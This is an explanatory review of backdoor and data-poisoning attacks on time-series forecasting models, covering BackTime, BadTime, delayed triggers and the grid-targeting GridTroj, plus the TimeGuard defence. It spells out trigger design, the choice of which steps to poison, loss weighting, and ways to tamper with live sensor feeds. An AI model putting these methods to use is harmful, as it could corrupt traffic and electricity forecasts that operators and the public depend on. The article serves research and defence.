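A forecasting model predicts the next values of a series from its recent ones. Cities can use traffic forecasts to time traffic lights, and electricity companies use forecasts of demand and solar power to decide when to charge batteries.

Forecasting models usually learn from a sliding window. Suppose 358 road sensors each report a vehicle count every five minutes. The training program takes 24 consecutive readings from every sensor, gives the model the first 12 and trains it to predict the other 12. It then moves the window forward one step and repeats. One long recording provides thousands of overlapping examples, and nobody has to label them because the later readings are the correct answers.

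### A false peak in the next hour

An attacker who targets a classifier chooses a label. An attacker who targets a forecasting model chooses a target pattern, which is the shape that the forecast should take. Suppose one sensor has been counting about 200 vehicles every five minutes, and its readings have a standard deviation of 100 over the whole record. The attacker replaces the last four readings with 180, 220, 180 and 220, and the backdoored model predicts a peak that won't happen:

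| Minutes ahead | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without the trigger | 201 | 200 | 199 | 200 | 201 | 200 | 200 | 199 | 200 | 201 | 200 | 200 |
| Target pattern | 210 | 220 | 230 | 240 | 230 | 220 | 210 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Forecast with the trigger | 208 | 217 | 228 | 236 | 229 | 221 | 212 | 203 | 200 | 201 | 199 | 200 |

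To plant this backdoor, the attacker picks moments in the training record and inserts the trigger, followed by the pattern, into the readings. Both must look plausible because both appear in the training data.

An attacker has less freedom in timing a trigger for a forecasting model than for a classifier. When editing a stored heartbeat recording, the attacker can see the whole series before adding the trigger. But to make a traffic model forecast a false peak starting at 18:00, the attacker has to alter the readings from 17:40 to 17:55 as they arrive, without knowing what the traffic will do next.

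Overlapping windows cause another difficulty. The altered stretch is 11 steps long, and 34 different windows contain at least part of it. Only one of them has an input that ends with the trigger and a forecast period that begins with the pattern. The others contain fragments, which could teach the model something else.

The variables also influence one another. A model may use an upstream sensor's readings to predict traffic downstream, so a trigger in those readings can change the downstream forecast.

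### How BackTime builds its triggers

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first backdoor attack on forecasting models. The attacker alters the training data without knowing which network the victim will train.

In BackTime, the attacker first trains a clean surrogate model and chooses to poison the 3% of time steps that it forecasts worst. Lin and colleagues had sorted the time steps in one traffic dataset into ten groups by the clean model's forecast error and poisoned one group at a time with a simple trigger. The attack worked best on the steps with the highest error.

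The program next measures how similarly the attacked variables behave. For each one, it keeps the 200 lowest frequencies of the whole record, which capture trends and daily cycles, and a small network turns them into a vector. The cosine similarity between two vectors becomes the weight of the link between those variables. A graph network then takes the six readings before the trigger as input, passes messages along these links and produces four new values for each variable. The attacker can therefore compute the whole trigger before altering the first reading.

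The generator tended to make its triggers very large, since models learn large deviations easily. BackTime therefore limits them with

$$g=\Delta\tanh(\hat g)$$

where ĝ is the generator's raw output and Δ is 0.2 standard deviations. The pattern may depart from the last reading before the trigger by up to 0.4 standard deviations. A further penalty keeps the sum of each trigger's values near zero, so that the trigger fluctuates like ordinary noise.

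As in the Graph Trojaning Attack, choosing the trigger is a two-level problem:

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\beta(t)\,L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(P_t),F_t\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L\big(f_\theta(P_t),F_t\big)\Big]$$

P_t and F_t are the past and future parts of the poisoned window at time t. The program solves this approximately by updating the surrogate model and the generator in turn.

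The weight β(t) deals with the fragments and is what Lin and colleagues call soft identification. It is zero unless the input contains the whole trigger. Otherwise it equals the share of the pattern that lies in the forecast period. In the example, seven of the 34 windows count, with weights falling from 7/7 to 1/7. (The paper calls the weighting function decreasing, but the one it uses rises with the share of the pattern.)

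### How closely the forecast follows the pattern

Researchers measure attacks on forecasting models with the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between two series. They don't use an attack success rate, because a forecast can follow the target pattern more or less closely. The clean error compares forecasts on ordinary inputs with the actual values. The attack error compares forecasts on triggered inputs with the target pattern, so a lower value means a stronger attack. In the example, the attack error over the seven steps of the pattern is 2.1 vehicles, compared with 22.9 for a flat forecast of 200.

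Lin and colleagues tested three networks on five datasets. The table gives averages for a cone-shaped pattern. The first three datasets contain vehicle counts from California, Weather contains meteorological readings, and ETTm1 comes from an electricity transformer.

| Dataset | Variables | Clean model, clean error | Clean model, distance from pattern | BackTime, clean error | BackTime, attack error | Fixed random trigger, attack error |
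|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 358 | 17.27 | 35.62 | 18.23 | 17.52 | 21.99 |
| PEMS04 | 307 | 24.34 | 46.82 | 22.60 | 26.17 | 30.01 |
| PEMS08 | 170 | 19.30 | 40.66 | 19.67 | 21.48 | 34.69 |
| Weather | 21 | 12.75 | 94.43 | 8.43 | 15.49 | 23.76 |
| ETTm1 | 7 | 1.25 | 2.58 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.59 |

On the traffic data, the backdoored models followed the false pattern about as closely as they forecast real traffic. But a fixed random trigger had much of the same effect. Lin and colleagues say that BackTime did best on every network on PEMS04, but the random trigger beat it on one of them (16.67 against 25.92, where lower is better). The clean error on Weather fell by a third after poisoning, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

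The distance for the clean model comes from inputs without the trigger, so the table doesn't show how the trigger affects a model with no backdoor. The trigger replaces the last four readings with values close to the reading before them, which hides any real rise or fall. The pattern starts from that same reading, so the trigger might move a clean model's forecast towards the pattern too.

The 3% rate also understates how much the attacker changes. The PEMS03 training set has about 15,700 time steps, so 3% is about 470 poisoned moments, each with 11 altered steps. If the altered steps don't overlap, the attacker changes a third of the time steps at 30% of the sensors, or about a tenth of all readings.

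### BadTime and longer forecasts

BackTime attacks forecasts of 12 steps, which is an hour of traffic. Planners often need much longer forecasts. BadTime, by Xiang and colleagues, attacks forecasts of 96 to 720 steps. Its attacker has more power than BackTime's, because they train the model for a customer and can change the loss as well as the data.

A short trigger just before the forecast has little influence hundreds of steps later. BadTime therefore uses a graph attention network to find the variables that most affect the target, and spreads the trigger over them. It then looks for the delay at which each variable best correlates with the target. If temperature affects electricity demand several hours later, the temperature part of the trigger goes several hours before the end of the input. In the main tests, the trigger changed 14 readings in each of two variables, and the false pattern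 appeared in one variable.

The pattern is also a small part of what the model has to learn. With a 96-step forecast, it covers 52 steps of one variable, which is 7.7% of the output values in a dataset with seven variables and 0.17% in one with 321. An ordinary loss averages over all the output values, so the clean ones would dominate. BadTime computes separate averages for clean examples, for the target variable in poisoned examples, and for the other variables in those examples. The attacker can then give more weight to the average for the target variable.

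BadTime draws 30% of its examples from windows whose real future already resembles the pattern and 70% from windows whose real future resembles it least. With only the first kind, the model could learn to predict the pattern from the ordinary readings and ignore the trigger.

Across six networks and seven datasets, the average attack error, apparently in standard deviations, was 0.288 for BadTime and 0.673 for BackTime. Error on clean data rose by 0.7% on average. Xiang and colleagues tested longer forecasts on one network and one dataset, hourly readings from an electrical transformer.

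| Steps forecast | Steps in the pattern | Clean model, distance from pattern | BackTime, attack error | BadTime, attack error | BadTime, clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 52 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 | 0.435 |
| 192 | 105 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 | 0.459 |
| 336 | 184 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 | 0.474 |
| 720 | 396 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 | 0.508 |

In the claimed 720-step attack, the false pattern fills only the first 396 steps, about 16 days. The attack error also covers the remaining steps, where the model should forecast the true future. Still, steering two weeks of hourly forecasts with 28 altered readings is far more than BackTime achieved.

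The comparison with BackTime is unfair, though, because BackTime was designed for an attacker who only supplies data. Xiang and colleagues also tuned two of BadTime's loss weights for each combination of network and dataset. When they replaced BadTime's trigger with a fixed random one and kept the rest of the method, the attack error was 0.525, still well below BackTime's 0.750. Much of BadTime's advantage therefore seems to come from control over training.

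The customer can remove most of the backdoor's effect by fine-tuning. On three datasets, ten passes over half of the clean training data removed 86% to 95% of the effect, while using 5% of the data removed 18% to 52%. Xiang and colleagues object that fine-tuning on half the data repeats much of the training the customer paid someone else to do. But they measured about six seconds for one full pass over the transformer data on a single H100 processor, so the repair would take about half a minute. The objection is stronger for larger datasets.

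### A peak that comes later

With BackTime, the pattern always starts right after the trigger and at the same time in every attacked variable. Liu, Liu and colleagues let the attacker choose a separate delay for each variable (*Beyond Immediate Activation*, 2026). Their hypothetical attacker wants false congestion on the side roads before the main road, to block the detours first.

The trigger must indicate the delay, so the generator receives the delay as an extra input, encoded as a smooth bump of weights over the possible starting positions. For a delay of three steps, the weights for delays of 0 to 5 are about 0.00, 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. The generator learns to produce differently shaped triggers for different delays, and the victim's model learns which shape goes with which delay. Removing this input raised the attack error on one network from 16.94 to 30.64.

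Liu and colleagues tested two generators, one based on BackTime's and one that works backwards from the desired forecast to the trigger. Their attack errors were 17.52 and 17.79 on PEMS08, compared with 25.10 for BackTime, and 3.68 and 3.48 on Weather, compared with 23.22. The test used random delays for each variable, but each BackTime model had learned a single delay, so BackTime was almost certain to do worse. A simpler method, which copies the real readings that preceded a similar shape, had an attack error of 18.61 on PEMS03, lower than that of one of the two new generators.

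The delays were also much shorter than in the imagined attack, which needs delays of up to two and a half hours. A seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes with these traffic sensors.

### From a wrong forecast to a wrong decision

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents GridTroj, an attack on forecasting for electricity distribution. An operator forecasts quantities such as solar output, and a program uses the forecast to schedule batteries, voltage equipment and the charging of electric cars. A badly wrong forecast can be harmless, for example if it misses a peak when nobody acts on it, so GridTroj chooses its pattern by the damage that pattern would do.

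The attacker changes one part of the forecast at a time and recalculates the schedule to find the hours when an error costs most. They then search past records for real segments that would lead to expensive decisions at those hours, and adjust these segments within physical limits. The attacker places the trigger in the parts of the input that most affect the forecast for those hours, and includes an estimate of the operating damage in the trigger's training.

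Chen and colleagues simulated the attack using a public dataset and four standard test networks with 13 to 123 connection points. They solved for the schedule and applied it to the recorded conditions. The table shows how far the result was from the best possible schedule, with the published gaps read as fractions, and how often voltages left the permitted range of 5% either side of normal.

| Task | No attack | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
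|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0%, 0.12% | 46.2%, 0.43% | 59.9%, 0.58% | 87.3%, 0.80% |
| Scheduling by cost | 1.3%, 0.07% | 13.3%, 0.15% | 15.0%, 0.18% | 18.5%, 0.28% |
| Both, with electric cars | 3.1%, 0.14% | 17.2%, 0.30% | 19.9%, 0.40% | 27.8%, 0.48% |

GridTroj did the most damage in all three tasks, but in two of them the older attacks did more than half as much. These results contradict Chen and colleagues' own claim that the older attacks often fail to cause meaningful disruption. Voltage violations averaged below 1%, so the harm was mainly a worse and more expensive schedule.

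In one example, the false forecast predicted too much solar power. The battery didn't store enough energy beforehand, so the simulated operator bought electricity at peak prices and cut drivers' evening charging. When the operator couldn't cut charging, the scheduling program found no solution that satisfied all its limits. This result is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a real network would fail.

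### Why defences for classifiers fail

In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 defences from classification to forecasting and found that most gave little protection. One reason is that the attacker usually poisons only some of the variables, or channels. If a suspicion score doubles on 30% of the channels, the average for the whole window rises by only 30%. If the attacker alters one channel in 321, the average barely changes. Defences that try to reconstruct the trigger have the same problem, because they spread their search over all the channels.

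Other defences look for training examples that the model learns unusually fast or slowly. This can expose false labels in a classifier, but in Nguyen and colleagues' forecasting tests, the losses on poisoned and clean windows became similar within a few training passes. Overlapping windows reduce the difference further, because many of them contain only part of the altered stretch. STRIP, which mixes each input with others, did no better than chance against BackTime and took roughly 85 to 110 times as long as forecasting alone, depending on the dataset.

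TimeGuard therefore evaluates each channel of each window separately, so a window with one suspicious sensor can still contribute data from its other 357. Training starts on a pool of channel and time combinations that look reliable, based on how the model learns them and how they compare with similar stretches of data. The pool grows as training continues. TimeGuard chooses additions using distances between windows as well as low loss, to avoid readmitting poisoned windows that closely resemble each other.

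For a defence, a high attack error is good. These are averages over three networks on PEMS03:

| Defence | BackTime, clean error | BackTime, attack error | Random trigger, clean error | Random trigger, attack error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.61 | 14.20 | 17.63 | 17.77 |
| Spectral, which filters whole windows | 18.67 | 15.25 | 18.39 | 18.36 |
| ABL, which relies on training loss | 18.76 | 14.48 | 19.64 | 19.10 |
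| Fine-pruning | 18.69 | 19.74 | 19.02 | 31.64 |
| PDB, which intervenes during training | 18.97 | 22.40 | 18.63 | 54.69 |
| TimeGuard | 18.05 | 39.30 | 17.93 | 104.68 |

TimeGuard raised clean error by 2.5% against BackTime and 1.7% against the random trigger, less than any other defence in the table. Unlike fine-pruning and PDB, it doesn't need a trusted set of clean data.

A high attack error shows that the forecast no longer follows the attacker's pattern, but not that the forecast is accurate. The 39.30 is close to the distance that Lin and colleagues measured for clean models on the same dataset, so those forecasts may be back to normal. The similarity also suggests that BackTime's trigger has little effect on a model without the backdoor. The 104.68 is about three times the clean models' distance, so at least one of the three networks may have produced wild forecasts when the trigger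 appeared. Measuring the error against the real traffic with the trigger present would show whether the forecasts are accurate.

### Who could alter live readings

All four attacks need someone to change the readings while the model is in use, but the researchers tested them only on recorded data. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tamper with a few sensors or smart meters, falsify readings in transit, or break into a data feed.

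By default, BackTime uses 30% of the sensors, which is 107 on PEMS03 and too many for someone to tamper with at the roadside. BadTime needs two, but the attacker can't choose freely which two. The California system collects data every 30 seconds and combines it into five-minute values, so a tampered sensor would have to send ten false readings for each step of the trigger.

Liu and colleagues also mention controlling the traffic itself. A convoy could add 20 vehicles to a count, but a trigger that lowers counts as well as raising them requires holding traffic back at the right minute on several roads. Warming a thermometer to change its reading would be much easier.

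Operators could detect tampering by comparing related measurements. Cars that pass one sensor should soon reach the next, and the meter readings on a power line should add up to roughly the power supplied to it. Chen and colleagues found that BackTime and BadTime sometimes produced data showing solar power at night, which a simple check would catch. Their own attack respects such limits, but it needs access to the inputs and outputs of the operator's forecasting and scheduling programs.

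A company that supplies the data feed would have the best opportunity to plant and trigger a backdoor, because it controls both the historical record and the live readings. It could also mislead a model with no backdoor by sending false readings, but a backdoor lets it control the shape of the forecast with changes small enough to pass for noise.
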